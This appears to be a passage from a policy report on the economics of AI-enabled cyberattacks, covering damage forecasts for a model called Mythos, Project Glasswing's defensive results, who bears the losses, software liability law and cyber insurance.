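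It also depends on how many flaws there are. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described two possibilities in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. If Mythos is one step beyond human ability, the number of flaws is huge but finite, and defenders can eventually fix them all. If each new model finds kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined, the dangerous first months recur with every release. We can't yet tell from the evidence which is right, so the long-run rows of any table like the one above are mostly guesses about this.

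### Counting damage for 6 to 12 months

Halstead and Righetti recommend that AI developers deciding which abilities need safeguards count damage for about 6 to 12 months after a release. Their main reason is that open-weight models have been about six months behind the best closed ones. Once an equally good open model exists, attackers can use it without safeguards, so safeguards on the closed model no longer prevent much damage.

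They also argue that regulation won't close this gap. Many rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Each year, better algorithms make a given amount of computing two to six times as effective, and a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computing. So within a year, a developer can match today's best models while staying below the limit.

This argument is sound about which losses a developer can prevent, but it gives a lopsided measure of net damage because the count ends at about the time defenders start to benefit. In the example above, a 12-month count gives a loss of $10 billion and an 18-month count gives a gain of $5 billion. A developer deciding on safeguards has reason to use the shorter period, but anyone asking whether such models make the world safer or more dangerous has to look further ahead and accept a much less certain answer.

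The argument also assumes that somebody will publish the open model. If governments or developers prevented that, a closed model's safeguards would stay useful for longer, so the period over which to count damage would also be longer.

### Crediting defenders with low-skill attacks

Anterola and colleagues tested how much their $67.9 billion figure depends on ignoring defenders by assuming that AI helps defenders stop some of the extra low-skill attacks. These attacks, such as phishing, common malware and email fraud, account for $49.65 billion of the total.

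| Share of added low-skill damage prevented | Total added damage a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

Anterola and colleagues chose low-skill attacks because they think defensive AI is most advanced there, though they call this their own judgement. A large email provider can learn from the millions of phishing messages it sees, while each criminal sees only their own. The percentages are also assumptions. Even if defenders stopped 100% of low-skill attacks, skilled attacks would still add $18.25 billion in damage.

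The calculation can never produce a net benefit, because the only benefit it counts is defenders stopping attacks that the model added. Defenders could also use the model against the $500 billion of cybercrime that happens without it. If they prevented 13.6% of that, net damage would be zero. That share would be hard to reach with a model that finds and repairs software flaws, since much of the $500 billion is fraud that needs no software flaw and another $100 billion of it is defence spending. But the range of possible gains for defenders is wider than the table shows, and at the upper end the model would reduce total damage.

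### What Project Glasswing did for its members

The best evidence on what defenders do with such a model comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), by an economist at Queen Mary University of London. Mosk used the public register that gives each disclosed software flaw a reference number. He compared 13 Glasswing members, the twelve launch partners (counting Anthropic itself) and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. The comparison covers the six months before and after the members got Mythos Preview. It removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general rise in bug-hunting.

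Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month. Relative to the Chinese firms, its disclosures then rose by about 120%, or 36 more a month. Disclosures of flaws with a high potential impact rose by about 150%. The median time between reserving a reference number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms weren't clearing out old reports.

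Glasswing vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws that an outside programme reported to them, at least for the flaws that became public. Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

Independent bug hunters had no access to Mythos and now had to compete with the vendors' own searches. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Some of the benefit therefore reached companies that never had the model.

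It is less clear how much of the rise Mythos caused. The firms' own teams went from about 4 finds a month to 32, but that explains only a third of the increase, or two-fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had no credited finds in 2024. They may have been using public AI models, or the publicity may have drawn them to famous products. The increase was only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, which are more similar to the Glasswing firms, and the evidence for it is weaker. That comparison ends in May, before Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, so it may have stopped too early. Mythos probably had a large effect, but the increase it caused could be well below 120%.

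It is harder to tell whether any of this prevented attacks. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of flaws used in attacks did not change. Mosk attributes the decline to an increase in published flaws that nobody attacked. For example, if attackers use 7 of a company's 500 flaws and the company then publishes another 500 that nobody attacks, the share halves with no change in attacks. His counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in attacks in either direction, though they do rule out a doubling.

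Repairing a flaw prevents a loss only if someone would otherwise have exploited it. The 13 firms disclosed about 2,800 extra flaws in six months. If attackers had found all of these flaws and exploited them at the old rate of 1.8% within three months, about 50 more flaws would have been exploited. The real number is probably lower, since vendors used to learn of many flaws because someone was already exploiting them. The study also does not measure whether users installed the patches.

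Public repairs may also be a small part of the work. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, Anthropic reported that large technology companies were finding zero-days five to ten times as fast with Mythos, and that the project had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. The two figures cover different groups of organisations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that firms were finding flaws much faster than they could repair and publish them.

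Glasswing is also the most favourable case for defenders, because attackers didn't have the model. If the weights had been open, both sides would have got it on the same day. The study shows that large, well-staffed vendors can respond within months, but it can't show how much net damage an open release would cause.

### How often defenders are overwhelmed

*Cyber Superstorms* (2026), an essay on AI and security, argues that the number of flaws matters less than the frequency of "superstorms", events in which a flaw is so serious and widespread that defenders across many industries have to drop everything else for weeks. Attackers used only about 0.5% of 48,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities.

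It lists 15 of them from 2014 to 2025, counting WannaCry and NotPetya as one event. The average is 1.25 a year, but the rate rose from 0.5 a year in the first half of the period to 2 a year in the second.

The best-documented case is Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in Log4j. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to it, and about half of security teams worked on it for weeks or more than a month. In a survey, 27% of organisations said they had become less secure in other areas because the repairs took so much staff time. The essay uses this case to estimate a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion per event and sets out three scenarios for AI.

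| Scenario | Superstorms a year | Response costs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 1.25 | About $1 billion to $12 billion |
| Conservative | 2 to 3 | $2 billion to $30 billion |
| Moderate | 4 to 6 | $4 billion to $60 billion |
| Severe | 8 to 12 | $8 billion to $120 billion |

The frequencies in the scenarios are assumptions. Log4Shell's cost also seems too high to use for every event, since Log4Shell was one of the largest on the list, and some of the others were emergencies because of what attackers might do rather than what they did.

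The essay's best point is that the cost can rise faster than the number of events, because the same people handle all of them. Suppose each superstorm occupies a company's security team for a month, and superstorms arrive independently. The chance that another begins before the team has finished is about 10% at the historical rate and about 57% at ten a year. Teams still dealing with the last emergency install the next patch later, which gives attackers a longer patch gap to exploit.

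This makes it harder to say how much credit defenders should get for finding flaws, because each new patch helps a company that has the staff to install it but burdens one that doesn't. Mosk found no sign of congestion at the large vendors, but he did not observe the organisations that install their patches, and a small firm or a hospital is more likely than Microsoft to fall behind. Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits mostly helps to find flaws, while the essay argues that most of the cost is in fixing them.

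### The forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars

In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the best-known forecast of the damage from an unrestricted release. He expected hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about $1 trillion, if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos in February or published them the day after his forecast. The forecast includes no calculation or time period, but a figure that large depends on several assumptions.

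Many attackers would have to be able to run the model and use it within months, before equally good open models appeared or defenders caught up. The flaws it found would have to stay unpatched that long. In April this last premise looked strong, because more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos had found were unpatched, and in February Glasswing did not yet exist.

The losses could come from a large rise in ordinary cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues' table gives about $164 billion a year for public access if existing criminals also improve, and doubling that for open weights gives about $330 billion. The losses could also come from a smaller rise plus a catastrophe. Adding one worm at Halstead and Righetti's rough upper bound of $150 billion to Anterola and colleagues' standard open-weight figure of $135.8 billion gives about $286 billion.

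Gross damage could therefore reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but only with generous assumptions about ordinary crime or a very bad worm. Reaching $1 trillion would require worldwide cybercrime losses to triple, or six or seven worst-case worms. The claim that there is "a substantial chance" of that is hard to defend using the published estimates. Both figures fall further once we subtract the damage that other models would have enabled a few months later.

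Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, responded to fears of this kind the same month in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, without naming Greenblatt. He disputed that anyone who downloads such a model can use it. The largest open models had about 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Lambert guessed that Mythos might have about 8 trillion and that running it would take around 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. An attacker would also need software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. He concluded that the best attackers would get better tools, without teenagers getting a superweapon.

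He also noted that people had predicted disaster from open models in 2019 and again in 2023, and that neither prediction had come true. He conceded that the danger was much more concrete this time, and that he didn't know how good Mythos was or how much its partners could repair in a few months.

Lambert's cost argument holds for hobbyists but is weak for everyone else. Carlini and colleagues' search of OpenBSD produced several dozen findings for less than $20,000, or two days at Lambert's price of $10,000 a day. A ransomware gang or a state can easily afford that. One group could also rent the chips and sell access to hundreds of others, just as the makers of ransomware already rent it out. If a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computing each year, the price will fall to between $3,400 and $6,300 a day within a year. The cost does slow the model's spread, which gives defenders time,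 but it doesn't stop the groups that cause the most expensive losses.

### What has happened since April 2026

Nobody has published the weights of Mythos, so the nearest test of the forecast is how close open models have come to Mythos. Stamos predicted in April that within about six months open models would match the leading models at finding flaws, and that every ransomware gang could then find and use new flaws.

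The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, assessed the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 in July. In one of its tests, ExploitBench, a model tries to write working exploits and is scored on the share of attack goals it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1.

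This agrees with the British institute's measurement. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so a lag of four to seven months puts it level with closed models from November to February, before Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 also trailed the leading closed models but did better than GLM-5.2, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, and a researcher has already used Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software.

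Stamos's forecast therefore looks partly right. Open models can find unknown flaws, but these tests don't show any of them matching Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A state may be further along than its companies' public models suggest. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will have models with such abilities in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already.

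There is also some evidence of attacks. *Cyber Superstorms* cites Google's disclosure of the first documented case in which attackers used a zero-day that AI had helped develop. Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, though the attackers used known weaknesses. In Mosk's data, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers used did not noticeably rise. These counts of attacks and flaws don't translate into dollars. The FBI's total for 2026 won't come out until 2027.

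Ordinary growth in such totals could easily hide a rise of $68 billion a year, but a rise of $300 billion would be much harder to miss. If the final figures show no rise close to that size, it will be reasonable to conclude that restricted models, jailbreaks and weaker open models together did not cause damage on the scale Greenblatt described.

It would not refute his forecast, which was about a release that never happened. It would also be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophic worms. In the previous section's worked example, a release raised the yearly chance of a major worm from 4% to 12%. Eight months would pass without a major worm 97% of the time at the lower rate and 92% of the time at the higher rate, so a quiet period would hardly help to tell the two rates apart.

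By the time an open model matches Mythos Preview, Glasswing members will have been repairing software for months, so low losses could mean that the head start worked. A better test would be software that got little of this attention, such as the software in the Chinese-made routers and cameras in Mosk's comparison group. Their makers could not use Mythos, and attackers like to take over such devices in large numbers. The result would take time to appear, since for the flaws in the Chinese firms' products that attackers did use, the first public evidence of use came a median of 175 days after publication.

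## Who loses first: users, their customers and software vendors

Net damage is a worldwide total, but particular companies and people bear it. The first bearer of a loss is whoever suffers it when the attack happens, usually a user of the hacked software, such as a factory that can't ship its goods. The final bearer is whoever is still out of pocket after the parties have settled their contracts, changed their prices, claimed on insurance and gone to court. How much of the loss stays with the user depends largely on contracts the user signed before the attack.

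### One loss of $100 million

Suppose criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in a water pump manufacturer's inventory software. They encrypt the company's systems, and its plant shuts down for three weeks. The manufacturer spends $15 million on repairs and loses $45 million in profit. Its suppliers lose $15 million on canceled orders, builders waiting for pumps lose $25 million on delayed projects, and the vendor that sold the flawed software loses nothing.

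Over the next two years, an insurer pays the manufacturer $20 million, and the software vendor refunds a year's licence fee of $1 million. In the same period, the manufacturer pays $3 million to its suppliers and $4 million to the builders, as its contracts require, but it recovers $5 million from the builders by raising its prices.

| Party | First loss | Receives later | Pays later | Final loss |
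|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | $60 million | $26 million | $7 million | $41 million |
| Suppliers | $15 million | $3 million | $0 | $12 million |
| Builders | $25 million | $4 million | $5 million | $26 million |
| Software vendor | $0 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Insurer | $0 | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | $100 million | $33 million | $33 million | $100 million |

The vendor, which wrote the flawed code, bears 1% of the loss. The builders had nothing to do with the attack, but they end up slightly worse off than they were at first because they pay more in higher prices than they receive in compensation.

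The manufacturer can raise its prices only if its competitors raise theirs. If they weren't attacked, they have no reason to charge more, and most of the loss stays with the manufacturer's owners and staff. But a worm that stopped every pump maker at once would raise costs for all of them, so customers would probably pay a larger share of the loss.

The builders could try to sue the software vendor, but they have no contract with it. Their only loss is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to physical property. Negligence law often doesn't compensate such losses, partly because one mistake can cause an almost unlimited number of people to lose money.

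### How NotPetya's losses reached other companies

Few real attacks leave records good enough to fill in a table like this. NotPetya comes closest, because eight large listed companies reported what it had cost them. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020; final journal version 2023) traced the effects on those companies' corporate customers and suppliers.

The study compares changes in the profits of 233 customers and 320 suppliers with those of unconnected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. Its example is two American manufacturers of medical equipment. One ships with Maersk, which had a subsidiary in Ukraine and was hit, and the other ships with Evergreen, which wasn't hit. If the two manufacturers' profits moved together until June 2017 and then diverged, the likely cause is the loss of the shipper. The comparison is fairly convincing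 because a customer's own security didn't affect whether its shipper used infected Ukrainian tax software.

The customers' yearly profits, measured as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points. The median firm earned about 5% of its assets, so this is roughly a quarter of its profit. Profits fell by 2.9 points among customers with one to four suppliers in the hit company's industry, with no drop among those with five or more. The study found no measurable effect on the customers' own customers. It also found none on the eight companies' suppliers, which could perhaps still deliver their goods or sell them to somebody else.

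The affected customers absorbed the loss themselves by using up cash and drawing more on their existing bank credit lines. Their banks considered them riskier and charged them more interest, but the customers missed no more payments than similar firms and did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with suppliers in the hit company's industry than comparable firms had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the hit company itself. The $1.8 billion that the eight companies reported would mostly exclude that later loss of business.

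The direction of these effects is much more certain than the $7.3 billion total for customers. The study's published averages reproduce that total if each customer's profit falls by 1.3%. But the study measured a fall in profit equal to 1.3% of assets, which would come to about $118 billion a year for the same customers.

That figure isn't believable either, because it implies that the 54 or so largest customers lost about $1.8 billion each, or $96 billion in all, because one supplier stopped work for a few weeks. The 1.3 points are an average that weights all firms equally, whatever their size, and the largest firms probably lost a smaller share. The true total could be well above or below $7.3 billion, so it would be a mistake to apply the study's ratio of four dollars lost by customers for each dollar lost by the hit firms to other attacks.

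### Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers

NotPetya did almost no harm to suppliers, but the 2025 hack of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) hurt its suppliers badly. JLR stopped production for about five weeks from 1 September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyber events, put the cost at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers*.

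Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports that the estimate includes JLR's lost business and repairs, and its suppliers' lost business. The estimate is partly a forecast, because the centre published it in October 2025 and did not expect a full recovery until January. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience* reports that JLR bore more than half of the cost and its supply chain the rest. About 5,000 businesses were affected, so those other than JLR lost less than £190,000 each on average. A loss of that size could put a workshop with twenty employees out of business, but would barely affect a large steelmaker.

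Some suppliers were also waiting for money they had already earned. On 25 September, more than three weeks into the shutdown, JLR said it had restored enough of its invoicing systems to start clearing a backlog of payments to suppliers (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). Suppliers warned that many of them would collapse unless trading resumed quickly or they got financial help, according to The Independent's *Experts say Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack may be costliest*.

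The difference from NotPetya is most likely due to suppliers' dependence on one buyer. A firm that makes door panels for one carmaker can't sell them to another. In Crosignani and colleagues' data, suppliers with few customers seemed to lose more, though this could have been due to chance. Their sample also consisted mostly of large listed companies, whereas many of JLR's suppliers are small.

The British government guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, according to the cybersecurity news site teiss, so taxpayers will pay only if JLR doesn't repay it. The loan gave JLR cash to pay its suppliers but didn't compensate them for lost orders. The trade publication The Insurer reported that JLR had not finished arranging cyber insurance before the attack. If so, JLR had no insurer to share its part of the loss.

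Other companies are unlikely to get similar help. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, said in *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (2025) that a repeat would be unusual because JLR's supply chain includes so many businesses and voters in so many parliamentary constituencies. Ten thousand unconnected small firms that each lose the same amount would not have that political influence.

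### Why software vendors usually pay little

A typical licence for business software includes few guarantees about how well the software will work. It excludes consequential damages (knock-on losses such as lost profit) and caps other damages, often at the fees the customer paid over the past year. Under such a licence, the pump maker could recover none of its $45 million in lost profit from the vendor and at most $1 million of its $15 million repair bill.

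There is a reasonable argument for limiting a software vendor's liability. The vendor doesn't know whether a customer will use the software to plan staff holidays or to run a production line, and it would have to charge everyone more if it covered their lost profits. The customer knows what a shutdown would cost and can buy its own insurance or keep spare stock. But only the vendor can repair the code, and if its liability is capped at $1 million, it has little financial reason to spend $5 million looking for flaws that could cost its customers hundreds of millions.

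Open-source maintainers are even less likely to pay for the damage. Common open-source licences provide the code without a warranty, and most users never deal with the maintainer. A company may not know that its accounting program contains a volunteer's code. A successful lawsuit against that volunteer would recover almost nothing, and its main effect might be that other volunteers stop publishing their work.

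American law on software vendors' liability for hacks is unsettled. CSIS notes that SolarWinds was not held liable for the 2020 attack that spread through its software, and it found no firm precedent for cases in which the user took reasonable care and the software maker was at fault. Plaintiffs more often sue the company that was hacked. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had immediate costs of $221.5 million from a 2017 breach, then paid $575 million to $700 million in settlements and had to spend at least $1 billion on better security. A software user can therefore bear its own losses first and later end up paying for its customers' losses too.

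### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The best current test of such liability caps comes from an accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. According to Gizmodo, Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and estimates its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, before subtracting the $50 million it saved on fuel. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that CrowdStrike's contract with Delta limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages. CrowdStrike blames Delta for much of the loss, since other big airlines were nearly back to normal the next day.

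Delta is trying to get around the contract mainly by arguing that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Gross negligence is carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake, and courts in many places won't enforce a liability cap against it. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let this claim go ahead, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She also allowed a computer trespass claim, based on the allegation that CrowdStrike had promised not to add an unauthorised back door to Delta's machines.

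Some of Delta's other claims are no longer part of the suit. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge rejected fraud allegations about the period before the companies signed their 2022 contract, and that Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. CrowdStrike also argues that Georgia law bars Delta from recovering a purely economic loss this way. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the single-digit millions of dollars, which would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss.

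No court has decided whether the cap holds. According to CrowdStrike's quarterly filing of June 2026, the two sides were still in discovery, when each collects evidence from the other. In 2025, a federal court dismissed the case brought by passengers whose flights were delayed, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

The accident cost CrowdStrike about $196 million, after insurance, up to the end of April 2026. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* gives $60.1 million and $117.7 million for two financial years, and the following quarter added $18.1 million. The total excludes what the company gave customers in special packages to keep them. It is well under half of what Delta alone says it lost, and about 14% of CrowdStrike's revenue in that quarter. That revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier, so if the accident drove customers away, others more than replaced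 them.

A vendor whose software contains a flaw that criminals exploit is in a stronger legal position than CrowdStrike, because CrowdStrike's own update did the damage, while this vendor can point to a criminal who chose to attack. It is also hard to call a programmer grossly negligent for missing a mistake that every expert missed for 27 years. That defence gets weaker as AI makes such mistakes cheap to find, and it would be weaker still if the vendor's own AI search had found the flaw and nobody had read the report.

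### What European law changes

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't use licence terms to exclude this liability, and it remains liable to the victim even if a hacker's actions contributed to the damage.

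That sounds like the end of the vendor's protection, but the directive covers only certain victims and certain losses.

| Loss | Can the victim claim from the software's maker? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured when an attacker exploits a flaw in an insulin pump | Yes |
| Pipes burst in a family's home after an attack on its heating controller | Yes |
| A worm destroys a person's private files, which cost money to restore | Yes |
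| A thief uses a flaw to empty a person's bank account | No, because it is pure economic loss |
| A factory stands idle or its machines are ruined | No, because only individuals can claim |
| A builder's project is late because a supplier was hacked | No, for both reasons |

So the directive wouldn't shift any of the $100 million in the pump maker's case, or any of Delta's loss. It matters most for physical harm, which is a small part of the estimates of cybercrime. A successful claimant may get less if they carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Software on the market before the date stays under the older rules.

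The directive exempts free open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such code into a product it sells is liable for defects in the code, so the party that earns money from the code bears the cost.

The second European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, aims to prevent losses and does not compensate victims. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Makers must design their products securely and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, but makers must report flaws that attackers are already using from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and go to the state.

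A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the safety rules that apply to it, including those on cybersecurity. Anyone injured by a product can therefore use its maker's failure to follow the Cyber Resilience Act as evidence. A business can still rely only on its contract and ordinary national law, though it does get patches for longer.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

Users also bear losses from patching, even if they are never attacked. Someone has to test and install each patch, and a patch can break the system it was meant to protect. Breakage is more likely when there are many patches and little time to test them.

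Suppose installing a patch immediately has a 2% chance of causing a $2 million outage, for an expected cost of $40,000. Testing the patch for two weeks first cuts the chance to 0.2% and the expected cost to $4,000, but gives attackers two weeks to use the flaw. A successful attack would cost $10 million.

| Chance of an attack during testing | Expected cost of testing first | Expected cost of installing immediately |
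|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,000 + $10,000 = $14,000 | $40,000 |
| 1% | $4,000 + $100,000 = $104,000 | $40,000 |

The company should test a patch before installing it if attackers are slow, but install it immediately and accept more outages if AI makes them fast. Its expected cost per patch then rises from $14,000 to $40,000, even if nobody ever attacks it. CSIS reports that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use as a weapon fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026, so many companies that used to face slow attackers probably now face fast ones.

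In November 2026 a series of outages made people ask whether this was already happening. These are the causes that the organisations gave, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported them:

| Date | Organisation | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix it had been installing since the summer |
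| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the United States, for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' payments, which arrived late | A software bug that affected its hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance |

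The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage, but didn't say what its network fix was for.

The NSA's outage is the only one that an official connected to flaws found with AI. In October, AI helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up as expected after this patching, including at the NSA. His account fits the agency's own, since installing patches is routine maintenance.

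In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) blames decades of underinvestment in old systems, which plausibly explains the aviation failure in particular. In *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, McMillan (2026) describes a flood of patches, exhausted IT staff and incident-response firms so busy that they turn clients away. The two explanations are compatible, because a hurried patch is more likely to break an old and neglected system. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes former security officials who also warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause downtime. Counting the full cost of all five outages as damage from AI would still be wrong.

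Restricting a model to vetted defenders doesn't avoid the cost of patching. If they find ten thousand flaws, all of them need repairs, and every user of the affected software has to install them. This work is usually worth doing, but an estimate of the damage under trusted access omits its cost if it counts only the small amount of damage criminals would do with a leaked model.

The work of fixing flaws often falls to open-source maintainers who don't charge for it. Each report takes hours to check, repair and test, whether or not the flaw is serious. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security groups comes to $400 for each of the first 10,000 vulnerabilities that Project Glasswing found, which would pay a skilled programmer for a few hours. Many of those vulnerabilities, though, were in commercial products. GovAI's $100 billion figure for defence spending is based on market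 data, so it leaves out unpaid hours.

### Small firms, hospitals and owners of old devices

Large companies will probably lose the most money in total because they have the most to steal and the most output to interrupt, but small ones are more likely to lose everything. CSIS expects the heaviest losses to fall on small and foreign firms. Rich companies attract more ambitious attackers, but they can afford the best security and got access to Mythos first. A small firm that did get such a model might not be able to pay for the computing or for someone who understands the results.

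The customers in the NotPetya study survived on cash and bank credit that many small firms lack. Even the smallest quarter of those customers had average assets of $622 million. A bakery supplier with three weeks of cash and no credit line could go bankrupt over a delay that would give a listed company one poor quarter. CSIS suggests that AI developers, or a third party they trust, could scan small firms' networks without giving the firms the model. This would help the firms find flaws, but they would still need someone to fix them.

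Hospitals can't easily shut a system down to patch it, and their patients bear much of the harm from an attack. They also depend on suppliers whose services hackers can disrupt. The NotPetya attack disabled the dictation and transcription service that the software company Nuance sold to hospitals. Nuance put its own cost at $92 million, which doesn't include the time doctors lost without it. The same attack left the drug company Merck unable to fill some vaccine orders. A hospital that restores its systems within a week may report a modest loss while its patients are still waiting for postponed operations.

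Owners of unsupported devices won't get a patch. If a router's maker stopped updating it in 2020, an AI model can still find a new flaw in it, and the only fix is to replace the router. Replacing a million such routers at $100 each would cost their owners $100 million, as much as the whole attack on the pump maker. Most owners won't do it, because they often don't know about the flaw and may not be the ones it harms. Criminals commonly use hijacked routers to attack somebody else, and the routers keep working while they do. The first loss then falls on a stranger who has no contract with the router's owner or maker and probably can't identify either.

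## What cyber insurance would pay and where it stops

The pump maker in the previous section lost $60 million, and its insurer paid $20 million. The terms of most cyber policies leave a similar gap after a serious attack.

A typical policy has two parts. First-party cover pays the client's own costs, such as hiring investigators, restoring data, paying a ransom and replacing income lost during a shutdown. Third-party cover pays when other people sue the client or a regulator fines it, for example after thieves steal customers' records. Insurers now cover much the same risks, but the details still vary, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study by staff of the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors.

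The limit is the most the insurer will pay. The retention is the part of a loss that the client pays first. A waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, is how long a shutdown must last before the insurer pays for lost income. A sub-limit is a lower cap on one kind of loss, such as ransomware.

### The pump maker's claim

Suppose the pump maker's policy has a limit of $20 million, a retention of $1 million and a waiting period of 12 hours. Its plant was idle for 21 days. Its repair bill included $2 million for better machines than it had before, and insurers don't usually pay for improvements.

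| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Repairs and response | $15 million |
| Lost profit | $45 million |
| Better machines | −$2 million |
| Lost profit in the first 12 hours | −$1.1 million |
| Retention | −$1 million |
| Loss that qualifies | $55.9 million |
| Payment after the $20 million limit | $20 million |

The limit cost the company $35.9 million. The policy's other terms cost it nothing, because the insurer would have paid only up to the limit even without them. In other cases, such terms determine how much the insurer pays. A $10 million sub-limit on ransomware, which many insurers introduced after a sharp rise in such claims, would have halved the payment. A ten-hour shutdown would have cost the company about $900,000 in profit, and the insurer would have paid nothing.

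The builders who were waiting for pumps lost $25 million, and their cyber policies would probably pay nothing. Some policies include contingent business interruption coverage, which covers income lost because a supplier's systems failed. But it often applies only to suppliers named in the policy, which are mostly providers of computing services, and few builders would think to name a pump maker.

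Large companies buy higher limits, which Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, estimates at an average of about $120 million in the US and $90 million in Europe (reported by Mixides, 2026, in *Swiss Re sees cyber insurance growth opportunity*). About ten losses a year have exceeded $120 million in the past five years. Swiss Re suggests that some companies may need to double their limits. It would profit if they did, but these losses are still a good reason for companies to check whether their limits are high enough. Currat and colleagues cite an anecdotal figure of $750 million for the highest limits on sale, while the American health company UnitedHealth put the cost of a 2024 attack at $2.87 billion.

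### How much of the loss insurers pay

Insurers pay for only about 1% of the world's losses from cyber incidents, according to an industry estimate that Currat and colleagues cite. Swiss Re expects worldwide cyber insurance premiums to reach $16.4 billion in 2026. Even if insurers paid all of that out, it would cover 3.3% of GovAI's $500 billion baseline.

The 1% figure is misleadingly low for a business, because about $300 billion of the baseline is individuals' losses and everybody's spending on defence, which a business policy doesn't cover. If insurers pay out 60% of their premiums, or about $10 billion, they cover 5% of the remaining $200 billion. They cover more of the loss in some large attacks, such as NotPetya, for which they have paid about $3 billion of a $10 billion loss, or 30%. The share is higher still for companies that have a policy. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026)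 cites the broker Willis, which found that insurance covers a large majority of its clients' cyber losses. Willis is paid to arrange that insurance, so its figure is probably on the favourable side.

Most of the gap comes from companies with no policy. Swiss Re estimates that 60% to 70% of large companies have cyber insurance, compared with 40% to 50% of mid-sized ones, 10% to 20% of small ones and 5% to 10% of the very smallest.

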